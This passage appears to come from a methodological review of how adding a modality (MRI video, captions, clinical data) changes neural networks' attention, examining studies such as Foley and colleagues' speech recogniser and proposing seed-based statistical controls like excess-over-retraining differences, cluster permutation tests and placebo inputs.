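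The models also differ in size as well as input. The multimodal one has 37 million parameters and the film-only one 30 million. Yue and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42, which makes their runs repeatable but leaves only one model of each kind. Networks of different sizes don't start from matching weights even when they share a seed, so fixing it doesn't remove chance from the comparison. The gain in accuracy is fairly convincing for these three speakers. The shift in attention is plausible but unmeasured, and no experiment connects it to the gain.

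### Adding MRI video to sound

Foley and colleagues used this method in reverse order, starting with the sound and adding the film. They expected attention to show differences in timing between movements and the sounds they produce. They wanted a single speaker because vocal tracts vary from person to person, and a model trained on many people may not learn the exact relation between movement and sound.

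Their speaker read 460 sentences and some longer passages, and talked freely about topics such as food and travel. Removing the stretches without speech left 38 minutes of recordings in 767 clips. They used 70% of the clips, roughly 27 minutes, for training. They took the sound features from WavLM, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary speech. They took the video features from an image transformer tuned on ten of the 75 speakers in the collection that *A multispeaker dataset of raw and reconstructed speech production real-time MRI video* describes. Each model produces 768 numbers per moment.

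These features pass through three Conformer layers, each with a small feed-forward network before and after the attention and convolution steps. The result goes to an LSTM, a network that processes the clip in order and keeps a running memory. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into phoneme probabilities.

Foley and colleagues trained the whole system with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each frame the model outputs either a phoneme or a blank. Merging repeated phonemes and deleting the blanks then gives the transcript, so "blank, r, r, blank, o" becomes "r o". Many frame-by-frame labellings $\pi$ collapse into the same transcript, and the training maximises their total probability:

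$$P(\text{transcript} \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} \prod_{t} P(\pi_t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $t$ runs over the frames. This objective rewards the right order of phonemes but doesn't constrain their timing, so the model can output a phoneme somewhat before or after it is audible. That matters for the attention analysis, which relies on phoneme boundaries that a phonetician corrected by hand.

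The phoneme error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes divided by the number actually spoken. It was 0.21 with sound alone, 0.49 with film alone and 0.26 with both. The multimodal model therefore made about 24% more errors than the audio model, though Foley and colleagues describe it as "only slightly worse than the audio model". They also chose which models to report by their results on the test set, so all three rates are probably a little too low.

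The size of the model may have contributed to the extra errors. Feature concatenation doubles the length of each vector from 768 to 1,536. A standard attention layer has four square matrices of that width, so those matrices grow fourfold, from about 2.4 million to 9.4 million weights per layer. All of these weights are trained on the same 27 minutes of speech. The larger model could overfit, and it could also learn different attention patterns regardless of what the second half of the vector contains.

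The film features were probably not the best available either. Park, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), from the same group, used the same corpus in a follow-up, *Interpretable Modeling of Articulatory Temporal Dynamics from real-time MRI for Phoneme Recognition*. They reached an error rate of 0.37 from the film alone with an image network they trained for the task. The test clips differ, so this rate can't be compared directly with 0.49. But it suggests that Foley and colleagues' result applies to one way of encoding the film, and that better features might have helped the multimodal model.

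### Results by type of sound

All three of Foley and colleagues' models did best on nasals, liquids and vowels, and worst on fricatives, stops and affricates. The models differed more by place of articulation. The audio model was best on coronals, while the film model was slightly better on velars than on coronals. The multimodal model was worst on velars, so it doesn't seem to have benefited from the film where the film model did comparatively well. The film model was much worse on labials, the class for which *Audio–Vision Contrastive Learning for Phonological Class Recognition* reports the film's highest score among the places of articulation. The two results come from different speakers and tasks, but a general rule about which sounds benefit from film would have to explain both.

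The calculation of these rates may be flawed. As described, each phoneme's rate is the total number of errors in all sequences containing it, divided by the number of times it occurs. Suppose a clip has six errors and contains one *ch* and four *n*s. Applied literally, the formula gives an error rate of 6 for *ch* and 1.5 for *n*, even if the model recognised all five of these sounds correctly. Rare sounds would then look worse than common ones, which might explain part of the poor result for affricates.

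Foley and colleagues compared attention in the last Conformer layer. They averaged its four heads, computed each model's attention profile and z-scored the weights. They then cut out each phoneme with 25 milliseconds on either side, took the absolute difference between the two models at each time step, and averaged the results in ten time bins for each manner class. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap.

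The differences were generally larger towards the edges of a phoneme than in its middle. Liquids and vowels had the largest differences overall, throughout their duration, but the largest single difference was at the start of affricates. Foley and colleagues attribute the edge effect to coarticulation, which the film shows more clearly. They suggest the peak in affricates may have to do with the transition from stop to fricative.

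Both explanations are reasonable, but the analysis can't rule out artefacts. Foley and colleagues don't state whether the 25-millisecond margins fall inside the ten bins. If they do, the outer bins partly measure attention to the neighbouring sounds. They also don't say whether the bootstrap resampled frames, phonemes or whole clips, and they report no repeated training runs. Phonemes from the same clip share one attention table, so treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty.

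The differences between classes have a similar problem, because absolute differences depend on how much attention varies. Suppose that in both models, attention is strong but uneven on vowels and almost zero on the silent closure of a stop. Even if the models differ by the same percentage on both, the absolute difference will be much larger for vowels. The film therefore may not matter more for liquids and vowels, even though their absolute differences are larger.

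Foley and colleagues found that attention differed most on liquids and vowels, which both models recognise well, and they infer that added video can force a model to attend to different information. An equally good explanation is that these sounds offer plenty of evidence. If a model can recognise a long vowel from its beginning, middle or end, training does little to favour any one of them, and two models can come to attend to different moments by chance. Large differences in attention would then appear where they matter least for the output.

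The models' internal vectors looked more alike. The researchers averaged the convolution's output over each phoneme's duration and used t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Liquids, nasals and sounds like *s* and *z* formed clear clusters in both models, and the vowel maps were similar too. In the audio model, *t* and *k* had almost the same centre, while the model with film separated them better. This fits the phonetics, since the two sounds share manner and voicing but differ in place of articulation. But Foley and colleagues found no uniform change across the consonants.

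These maps can't show whether the difference in attention matters, because they average over each phoneme's duration and so lose the timing within it, which is what the attention analysis is about. Two models that gather evidence at different moments could therefore produce very similar maps.

### "A roll" and the case for earlier evidence

Foley and colleagues give only one detailed example of the differences, the phrase "a roll." The MRI frames show the tongue moving early for the *r* and the constriction for the *o* forming as the *r* ends. The multimodal model's attention peaks at the start of the *a* and late in the *r*, and falls to almost nothing right after each peak. The audio model's attention more closely follows the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels. Foley and colleagues conclude that information about a phoneme is probably available earlier when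 a model has the MRI frames, and that the multimodal model relies more on this information.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported for this phrase, because the film shows the early movement. The second half assumes that attention shows what the model relies on, and it also leaves a lot of freedom in matching peaks to movements. Coarticulation can explain both peaks, since the next sound is already forming at both moments. But it could also have explained a peak at the end of the *a*, when the tongue is even closer to its position for the *r*. In fluent speech, some movement towards the next sound is under way most of the time, so almost any peak could be matched to one.

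A stricter version of the claim would predict the direction of the change. For example, across many vowels before an *r*, attention should move earlier on average when the film is available. This can't be tested with the published class averages because they use absolute differences, which don't show direction.

Park and colleagues offer some evidence about timing that doesn't depend on attention. They retrained their recognisers on rearranged film frames. For raw video, shuffling the frames within each phoneme raised the error rate by 0.21, and reversing them raised it by 0.25. They take this to mean that the recogniser relies heavily on continuous movement and coarticulation cues.

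Their control results weaken this interpretation. Doubling the number of frames removes no information, yet it raised the error rate by 0.30, more than any other change to raw video. They suggest overfitting as the reason. When they used optical flow, which describes the motion between frames, shuffling within phonemes added only 0.04 to the error rate, while shuffling the order of the phonemes added 0.48. When they used average brightness in six regions of the vocal tract, shuffling within phonemes added more (0.15) than shuffling their order (0.07). They retrained the models each time, so these figures also include variation between training runs. The order of frames probably matters, but it is unclear how much of that effect comes from early movements.

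They also removed the six regions one at a time and retrained. The error rate rose most without the tongue tip (0.15) and the lips (0.13), and least without the soft palate (0.03). This indicates which movements carry useful information when the model has only silent film. A region that is vital in that case may add little once the model also receives the speaker's audio.

More recent work on vocal-tract MRI has tighter controls but doesn't compare attention. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Phonological Representations for Audio–Articulatory rtMRI Speech Classification*, used the same main classifier for every combination of inputs and trained each with three random seeds. On 12 speakers, every system that received sound clearly outperformed the one that received only vocal-tract outlines. Their classifier is an LSTM with a gate that mixes the two inputs, so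 it has no attention weights between time points to compare. The same experimental design with a transformer would answer several objections to the two earlier speech studies.

### Figures and captions

*MELINDA* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison in which one can predict where an added modality should direct the model. The task is to identify which experimental method produced a figure in a biomedical article. Many such figures have several parts, and the caption refers to one or more of them, for instance as "(B)". The image alone doesn't show which part the question is about, but a model that also receives the caption could use the letter to find it.

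Wu and colleagues compared an image network, SciBERT (a language model for scientific text) and VL-BERT (a transformer that reads image and caption together) on a dataset of 5,371 examples from 1,497 articles. When the models classified methods for detecting molecular interactions into broad categories, accuracy was about 70% with the image, 87% with the caption and 90% with both. The caption alone was thus enough to reach most of the combined accuracy, and adding the image raised it by a few points.

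One published comparison used Grad-CAM for the images and SmoothGrad for the captions to see what the models responded to. In its examples, the multimodal maps were more concentrated than the unimodal ones and gave less weight to words such as "from", "and" and "of". In one caption, the multimodal model responded to the word "fluorescence", but the caption-only model did not.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often each model focused on the correct sub-figure. In 20 randomly chosen test examples, the multimodal model did so 13 times and the image-only model 9 times. Twenty examples are too few to establish a gain from 45% to 65%. Both models were tested on the same 20 figures, so only the figures on which one was right and the other wrong can distinguish them. Wu and colleagues don't report how many there were.

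The most favourable possibility is that the multimodal model was right on all nine figures that the image-only model got right, and on four more. If neither model were really better, each of these four would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all four point the same way, in either direction, is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

Even if the two models' correct answers overlapped in the way most favourable to the multimodal model, p would be well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If they overlapped as little as the totals allow, the multimodal model alone was right on 11 figures and the image-only model alone on 7, and p is about 0.48. For p to fall below 0.05, at least six figures would have had to favour the multimodal model, with none favouring the other. Captions may well guide the model to the right sub-figure, but these counts are too small to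 show it.

The models also differ in architecture. The image-only model is a convolutional network with 44.5 million parameters. VL-BERT has 155.6 million and receives image regions from a separate object detector, which the image-only model lacks. Nishankar and colleagues found that how well Grad-CAM locates objects varies greatly between architectures, so the change of model alone, without the caption, could account for the four extra hits.

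One of Wu and colleagues' own examples shows that a more concentrated map can be concentrated on the wrong place. For a figure about yeast, the image-only and caption-only models focused closer to the relevant parts of their inputs, and both named the method correctly. The multimodal model focused elsewhere in the image and got the method wrong. This model also used an object detector, and some of the regions the detector proposed coincided with the area the model focused on. Wu and colleagues suspect that these regions contributed to the error. The detector had been trained on everyday photographs, which look very different from scientific figures.

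Wu and colleagues also analysed the words across the entire test set. They took the 20 highest-scoring words from each caption and compared how often the most common of these appeared in two tasks: identifying how an experiment detected an interaction, and identifying how it identified the molecules involved. With broad categories, the frequencies changed between the tasks by an average of 21.8% for the caption-only model and 33.4% for the multimodal one. They interpret the larger change as a sign that the multimodal model is more sensitive to the decisive words.

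With finer categories, the gap almost disappears, at 28.1% against 30.2%. The researchers suggest that these categories are hard for both models, but the training settings could also explain the original gap. Both models began with SciBERT's weights for text. VL-BERT then trained for 20 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00007, and the caption-only model for four passes at 0.000002. With a learning rate 35 times higher and five times as many passes, VL-BERT's weights could move much further from their starting values in each task. Its important words could therefore differ more between tasks even if the image contributed nothing.

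### Medical images and other recent comparisons

Published comparisons still usually rely on single examples. In the supplement to *Multimodal Vision Transformers with Forced Attention for Behavior Analysis*, Agrawal, Balazia and colleagues compare attention on one video frame with and without an extra input that outlines a person. With the outline, attention to the person's face increased and most of the background became darker. A second person in the background also received more attention, although the outline didn't include them. The added input evidently changed attention outside the area it marked, at least in this frame.

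*Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) avoided *MELINDA*'s mismatch in architecture by using the same image encoder for a model that receives only brain scans and for models that also receive clinical data, such as age and a short cognitive test score. The models had to distinguish healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. On a standard measure of how well a model separates the groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.764 with scans alone to about 0.85 with both. Clinical data alone scored 0.879, so adding scans to the clinical data didn't improve performance on this task.

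For three example patients, the heatmaps changed when the clinical data were added, but so did the diagnoses. The scan-only model classified all three as healthy, which was right for one of them. Both multimodal models recognised the two patients with a disorder but wrongly classified the healthy person as mildly impaired. Heatmaps of this type explain one chosen answer, so if the researchers mapped each model's own answer, some of the change comes from explaining "Alzheimer's disease" instead of "healthy", even where the models process the scan the same way. Brima and colleagues acknowledge that three examples don't allow a measurement across the whole group.

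In one of Brima and colleagues' models, the attention weights carry no information about what the model relies on. The model condenses the scan into one vector and the clinical data into another, then applies cross-attention from the scan vector to the clinical vector. With only one key, the softmax has a single score to normalise, so the weight is 1 for every patient. The layer adds a transformed copy of the clinical vector to the scan vector, and the scan has no influence on that copy, although Brima and colleagues describe the layer as re-weighting the clinical data depending on the scan. Comparing the attention weights of two such models would always show perfect agreement.

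*Lost in Translation* (2026) measured how similar a model's Grad-CAM maps were with and without text. The researchers classified small images of tissue, once by comparison with a prototype derived from images and once with guidance from text. When training and test images came from the same type of cancer, the two sets of maps correlated at 0.74 to 0.76 on average, and both highlighted glands and abnormal cell nuclei. The researchers conclude that the image already contained most of what the model needed, so the text had little to change. But a correlation of 0.75 leaves over 40% of the variance in one map unexplained by the other, and whether that correlation is high depends on how closely the maps of two image-only models would agree.

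In another medical case, the heatmaps changed although the added inputs contained no new measurement of the patient. In *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate further images from a colour photograph of the retina. These included a map of likely lesions and an imitation of fluorescein angiography, in which doctors inject a fluorescent dye and photograph the retina's blood vessels. Using all the images together raised the F1 score for recognising 20 conditions from 0.601 to 0.683.

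Zhang and colleagues show heatmaps for four patients and measure their overlap with lesions marked by three senior eye doctors. As the researchers added inputs, the highlighted areas became smaller and closer to the marked lesions. The added inputs can still help, because the networks that generate them learned from real dye images and from lesions marked by experts. But one of those inputs is an estimate of where the lesions are, so it partly supplies the answer used to score the heatmap.

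They also used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to estimate how much each input contributed to the predictions. The maps of lesions and of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, contributed least. Adding them still made the heatmaps more compact, so in this model the size of an input's effect on the heatmap was a poor guide to its estimated contribution to the diagnosis.

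## How much difference chance alone produces

Foley and colleagues and Yue and colleagues each compared a single trained model of each kind. But two models trained on exactly the same input also attend differently, because training starts from random weights, goes through the examples in random order and usually switches off random parts of the network. The random seed determines these choices. The retraining difference is the difference in attention between two models that differ only in their seed. A shift in attention is evidence about an added modality only if it is larger than the retraining difference.

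### Training the same model again

Madhyastha and Jain measured how much attention varies by chance in small text classifiers. They used convolutional networks and LSTMs, each with one attention layer, and trained them on film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital notes. They trained each model ten times with different random seeds, then compared the copies' attention on the same test texts. In one example, two copies classified a sentence correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed from copy to copy.

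That percentage is probably their Jaccard distance, calculated on each model's top fifth of words. If each model has $k$ top words and the two have $m$ in common, the distance is $1 - m/(2k-m)$. At 50%, the models share two thirds of their top words and disagree on a third of the words a researcher would highlight. The copies still agreed far more than two models picking at random, which would share only a fifth of their top words, for a distance of about 89%. The pattern held when Madhyastha and Jain used 100 seeds on three of the datasets, and gradient scores were unstable too.

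Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, ran a similar test on LSTMs with eight seeds, measuring differences in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. On short sentences from film reviews, attention changed surprisingly little with the seed. On hospital notes, which the model used to decide whether a patient had diabetes, attention was close to arbitrary for patients without the disease. This may be because no particular word in a note shows that somebody does *not* have diabetes, so the model has little reason to prefer one passage over another. Madhyastha and Jain also single out the diabetes notes as especially unstable. These notes average 1,858 words and the film sentences 19, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the notes in a second medical task are longer still and neither paper singles them out. Researchers therefore can't assume that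 the difference retraining makes on one dataset will be the same on another.

Both experiments are from 2019 and used models with a single attention layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough evidence for transformers in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small GPT-style language models in 26 configurations, with 50 copies of each two-, four- or eight-layer configuration and five copies of each twelve-layer one. They gave every copy the same 100 prompts, then matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention table. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical tables. In a model with eight layers, the best matches had an average similarity of 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth.

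A similarity of 0.70 is worse than it sounds. Attention weights are never negative, and the mask on later positions puts zeros in the same places in every table, so even very different heads look somewhat alike. Take one head in which every token attends only to itself, and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of $n$ tokens their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\Big)}$$

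which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty. Bali and colleagues report that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may be due to the measure itself, since unrelated tables look less alike on longer prompts.

Bali and colleagues found that the last layers were more stable than the middle ones, which supports Foley and colleagues' choice of the last layer for their speech comparisons. However, Foley and colleagues trained with the optimiser Adam, and Bali and colleagues found that AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made attention clearly more stable in the deeper models with almost no loss in performance. The vectors passed from layer to layer also differed less between copies than the attention did, although Bali and colleagues had to use a different similarity measure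 for each. Foley and colleagues' two models likewise have similar internal vectors but different attention, a combination that retraining can evidently produce without any added modality.

Attention sinks can vary much more. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained a transformer with about a million parameters from three random seeds. The three models put 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of their attention on the first token. Adding a gate after the attention step lowered the average from 31.6% to 26.1% over three seeds, a result they call inconclusive. With this much variation between seeds, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require roughly 180 training runs with the gate and 180 without it.

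The same network was much more stable when it was trained to predict only the final answer instead of every token. Its three copies then put 5.1%, 4.6% and 5.0% of their attention on the first token. So the difference between retrained copies also depends on the training objective. In z-scored profiles, this difference can be especially large when only one of the copies has an attention sink.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in copies of Pythia, a family of language models, trained from different random seeds. These heads appeared at consistent times during training, but their positions in the network varied between copies. Comparing copies head by head would therefore exaggerate how much retraining changes attention.

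### Why the expected difference is above zero

How large a difference should one expect from retraining alone? Let $X$ and $Y$ be the z-scored attention that two copies give to the same moment. Over many moments, their difference has mean 0 and variance $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two profiles. If the difference is roughly normal, its average absolute value is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$:

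$$E|X-Y| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{2(1-r)} = 2\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}$$

At $r = 0.8$, the average absolute difference is about 0.50 standard deviations of the profile. It shrinks slowly as the copies become more alike, to 0.25 at $r = 0.95$ and 0.11 at $r = 0.99$. Real attention is often skewed, which changes these numbers, but the difference can be zero only if the two copies agree exactly everywhere.

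Researchers usually add error bars with a bootstrap. Suppose there are 500 segments, such as 500 vowels, each with one absolute difference between the two models in a given time bin. The procedure is as follows:

1. Average the 500 differences. With $r = 0.8$, the result is about 0.50.
2. Draw 500 segments at random from the original 500, with replacement. Some segments come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
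3. Average the differences in this new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.
5. Drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these averages. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

The absolute differences have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the average of 500 independent differences has a standard error of $0.38/\sqrt{500} = 0.017$. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from about 0.47 to 0.54, which excludes zero even though both models received the same single modality.

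The interval could never have reached zero, because every average is taken over positive numbers. Error bars that stay above zero in a plot of absolute differences are therefore not evidence that the modality mattered. Adding more segments doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the interval around 0.50.

Signed differences solve only part of the problem. If the two copies differ in no consistent direction, the signed average over 500 segments will be close to zero. But one copy may attend slightly more than the other to the beginnings of vowels. If that adds 0.1 to the first bin, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16 and excludes zero. This difference would also appear in new recordings, even though it came from the seed.

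A better quantity to test is the excess over the retraining difference. This requires several copies of each kind of model. Let $C$ be the average absolute difference over all pairs made up of one unimodal and one multimodal model, $R_U$ the average over pairs of unimodal models, and $R_M$ the average over pairs of multimodal models. Then

$$\text{excess} = C - \tfrac{1}{2}(R_U + R_M)$$

For any one moment, twice this quantity is the energy distance. Its expected value is zero if both kinds of model have the same distribution of attention at that moment, and positive otherwise. If copies of the same kind of model correlate at 0.8 and models of different kinds at 0.7, the observed difference is 0.62 and the excess is 0.11, so retraining accounts for about four fifths of the observed difference.

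The formula includes $R_M$ because the multimodal model may vary more from seed to seed, particularly if it is larger. Suppose its attention to some moment has the same average as the unimodal model's but twice the spread. Subtracting only $R_U$ would then leave a difference seven times as large as the excess the formula gives.

A permutation test can show whether an excess is larger than chance would produce. With four models of each kind, the test calculates the excess for each of the 35 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four. If the true division gives the largest excess, the p-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. With three models of each kind there are only ten divisions, so p can't fall below 0.1 however large the effect is. The test therefore needs at least four copies of each model to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

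### What to resample

The interval from 0.47 to 0.54 assumed 500 independent segments. Segments from one recording are not independent, and a bootstrap covers only the variation in whatever it resamples. The choice of unit therefore determines what the interval means. Foley and colleagues don't name theirs. If they used 30% of the clips for the attention analysis, as they did for testing, their data contained roughly the following:

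| Unit | Approximate number | What resampling it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 68,000 | Almost nothing useful, since neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other |
| Phoneme | Several thousand | Variation between sounds, if those in the same clip were independent |
| Clip | 230 | Variation between utterances by this speaker |
| Speaker | 1 | Variation between people, which one speaker can't show |
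| Training run | 1 of each kind | The retraining difference, which one run can't show |

Treating phonemes as independent makes an interval too narrow. If a clip contains $m$ phonemes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the attention differences of two phonemes in the same clip, the variance of the average is about $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the phonemes were independent. With 30 phonemes per clip and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 3.9, so the interval should be nearly twice as wide. Drawing whole clips instead of individual phonemes corrects this.

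Researchers can resample clips to test whether these two trained models would differ on other recordings. Because resampling leaves both models fixed, it can't show whether training with video generally changes attention, however much test data they use. That requires comparing multiple training runs of each model.

Scores can vary much more across training seeds than across samples of the test data. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained text classifiers with 100 seeds each and separately bootstrapped the test data. When BERT, a widely used language model, classified the sentiment of financial news, its F1 score had a standard deviation of 0.006 across bootstrap samples and 0.111 across seeds, so a bootstrap alone would have missed nearly all of the variation. The figures were closer for another transformer, T5, on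 yes-or-no questions, at 0.012 and 0.020. Yuan and Zobel measured scores, not attention, and they didn't tune each model separately, which may have made some runs worse than they would be in practice.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a bootstrap that covers both sources at once. They trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds. Their Multi-Bootstrap draws a new set of seeds with replacement and, separately, a new set of test examples with replacement. It evaluates all the drawn models on all the drawn examples:

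$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x}\ell(x_i^*, s_j^*)$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of seeds, $n_x$ the number of examples, and $\ell$ the result of the model with seed $s_j^*$ on example $x_i^*$. The spread of $\hat\theta^*$ over many repetitions reflects both the limited number of training runs and the limited amount of test data.

Sellam and colleagues' main example concerns gender bias. The models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations, and the researchers measured how strongly the models' choices followed the share of women and men in each job. To reduce this bias, they either continued training an existing model on text with swapped pronouns or trained a new one on such text from scratch. Training from scratch lowered the correlation by 0.064 more than continued training did. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value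 of 0.005 for this difference, resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. Each of the partial tests ignores one source of variation, and here resampling only the seeds would have made an uncertain result look highly significant.

Sellam and colleagues compared each original model with a version of it that was trained further, so they could pair the two by seed. The original models' bias, measured as a correlation, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, which overlapped with the continued models' range of 0.0 to 0.4. Yet the average paired reduction of 0.162 had a p-value of 0.001, because most of the variation between seeds affected both members of a pair. An audio model and an audio-video model trained from scratch with different layer widths can't be paired this way, so researchers should draw the seeds for each kind of model separately but use the same drawn clips for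 both.

When applying the Multi-Bootstrap to the excess, one has to leave out pairs that compare a model with itself. The retraining difference is an average over pairs of models, and drawing with replacement often produces the same model twice. With five seeds, a fifth of all the pairs drawn would be of this kind. Their difference is zero, so including them lowers $R_U$ and $R_M$ and makes the excess too large. Three seeds are too few even with this adjustment, because there are only ten different ways to draw three from three with replacement when order doesn't matter.

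Comparing many pairs does not make up for having few models. Five models of each kind form 25 mixed pairs, but each model appears in five of them. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which measures how well interpretability tools carry over from one model to another, reports that resampling models gives intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs.

### Sixty comparisons at once

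Six classes of sound and ten time bins make 60 comparisons. If there are no real differences and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, three will look significant on average. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%.

The bins aren't independent, because neighbouring bins contain similar values. This correlation leaves the expected number of false positives at three but makes them more likely to appear next to each other. A run of three significant bins at the start of a phoneme looks like a coherent effect, and researchers can easily find a phonetic reason for it.

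The highest of 60 values also tends to come from a class with few examples, because averages over few examples fluctuate most. Foley and colleagues found the largest difference at the start of affricates, a rare class because English has only two. That peak may be real, but it could also be due to chance.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This is stricter than necessary for correlated bins, and it requires more training runs. A permutation test with six models of each kind can't produce a p-value below 0.002, so meeting the threshold would take seven of each.

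A cluster permutation test uses the correlation between neighbouring bins. Researchers calculate a test statistic for the excess in every bin and mark the bins above a fixed threshold. They join neighbouring marked bins within a class into clusters and sum the statistics in each cluster. Then they reassign the labels "unimodal" and "multimodal" among the trained models in every possible way, repeating the calculation each time and recording the largest cluster anywhere in the 60 bins. These largest clusters show what chance alone can produce, and an observed cluster is significant if it is larger than 95% of them. Four models of each kind are enough, because the test makes only one comparison, between the observed cluster and the largest chance clusters.

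The result applies to the cluster as a whole. It can't establish that the difference begins in bin 2 and ends in bin 4, since the borders depend on the threshold and on noise. For claims about individual bins, a simultaneous band is more suitable. In each bootstrap sample, one calculates how far every bin's value $\hat d_b^*$ lies from the original estimate $\hat d_b$, in units of that bin's standard error $s_b$, and keeps the largest of the 60:

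$$M^* = \max_b \frac{|\hat d_b^* - \hat d_b|}{s_b}$$

The band is $\hat d_b \pm c\,s_b$ in every bin, where $c$ is the 95th percentile of the $M^*$ values. It contains all 60 true values at once with a probability of about 95%. The value of $c$ is 1.96 for a single normally distributed bin, about 3.3 for 60 independent bins, and between the two for correlated bins.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a single number to test before they look at the data. Coarticulation predicts larger differences at the edges of a phoneme than in its middle, so they can subtract the average of the six middle bins from the average of the four outer ones. They still have to apply this calculation to the excess, because retraining differences may also be larger at the edges.

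### Giving the model a useless second input

A difference in attention clearly larger than chance would produce shows only that the unimodal and multimodal models differ systematically. The information in the added modality is one possible reason, but adding a modality by feature concatenation also makes the model larger, exposes it to extra variation during training, and may require different training settings.

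A model's size can affect its score more than an added modality does. In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) studied translation from English into German and French using pictures of what the sentences describe. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On the main German test, shrinking a text-only transformer from 49 million to 2.6 million parameters raised its score from 38.33 to 41.02, presumably because the larger one overfitted the 29,000 training sentences. Their best system with pictures reached 41.96. Comparing that system with the large text-only model would make the pictures appear to add 3.6 points, although most of that gain came from the smaller size.

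One control is to give both models the same architecture, training settings and number of training steps. If the multimodal model concatenates audio and video features, the audio model needs some input in the video channel. Zeros keep the number of parameters equal, but the weights attached to them have no effect on the output. A better choice is a placebo, an input that has the form of the added modality but carries no information about the example.

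Random noise can serve as a placebo, but video from a different clip is closer to the matching video because it has the same kind of smooth movement, with no relation to the sound. The pairing should change on every pass through the training data. Otherwise the model can learn to recognise each clip by the wrong video that always comes with it. Shuffling frames within a clip is less suitable because the shuffled video still shows which sounds occur somewhere in the clip.

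Researchers can separate two effects by training several copies each of the audio model, the placebo model and the real audio-video model. The difference between audio and placebo, beyond the difference among copies of the same model, shows how the wider network and the additional variation change attention. The difference between placebo and real video, measured the same way, shows what the content of the video changes. Foley and colleagues had so little training speech that a dozen small models would not have taken much computation.

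Wu and colleagues ran this experiment for translation. They replaced the picture features with random vectors, left everything else unchanged, and trained each model three times. Across three systems, three test sets and two languages, the models with real pictures beat the text-only model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the models with noise beat it in 13. The models with real pictures beat those with noise in 10 comparisons and lost in 8. Tuning the weight decay of the text-only model gave similar gains.

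Wu and colleagues conclude that the pictures had worked mainly as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting its training sentences too closely. In their systems, a gate between 0 and 1 controlled how much of the picture entered the translation. Its value began above 0.5 and fell during training to below one ten-billionth on average. The finished models therefore made practically no use of the pictures, although the pictures had influenced how the models developed. An added modality could similarly change which words or moments a model attends to by affecting its early training, even if the finished model makes no use of the second input.

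Replacing pictures with noise can also show when their content matters. Wu and colleagues masked the words that refer to visible things, which removed about 45% of the text. The text-only model then scored 11.39, while the multimodal model scored 11.40 with noise and 14.79 with real pictures, which supplied information that the masking had removed. The earlier result therefore applies to sentences that already contain enough information to translate. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023), a study of translation from English into Indian languages, also tested random image features and likewise suggests that gains may come from noise acting as a regulariser.

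Controls also need to be repeated with several random seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests the importance of selected attention heads by switching them off, and uses randomly chosen heads as a control. Eight more random choices confirmed the original control result in the language model OLMo 1B. In Pythia 1B, another language model, the original control had shown a large effect, but the repetitions showed that this effect depended mostly on which heads were picked. The paper recommends at least five seeds whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect.

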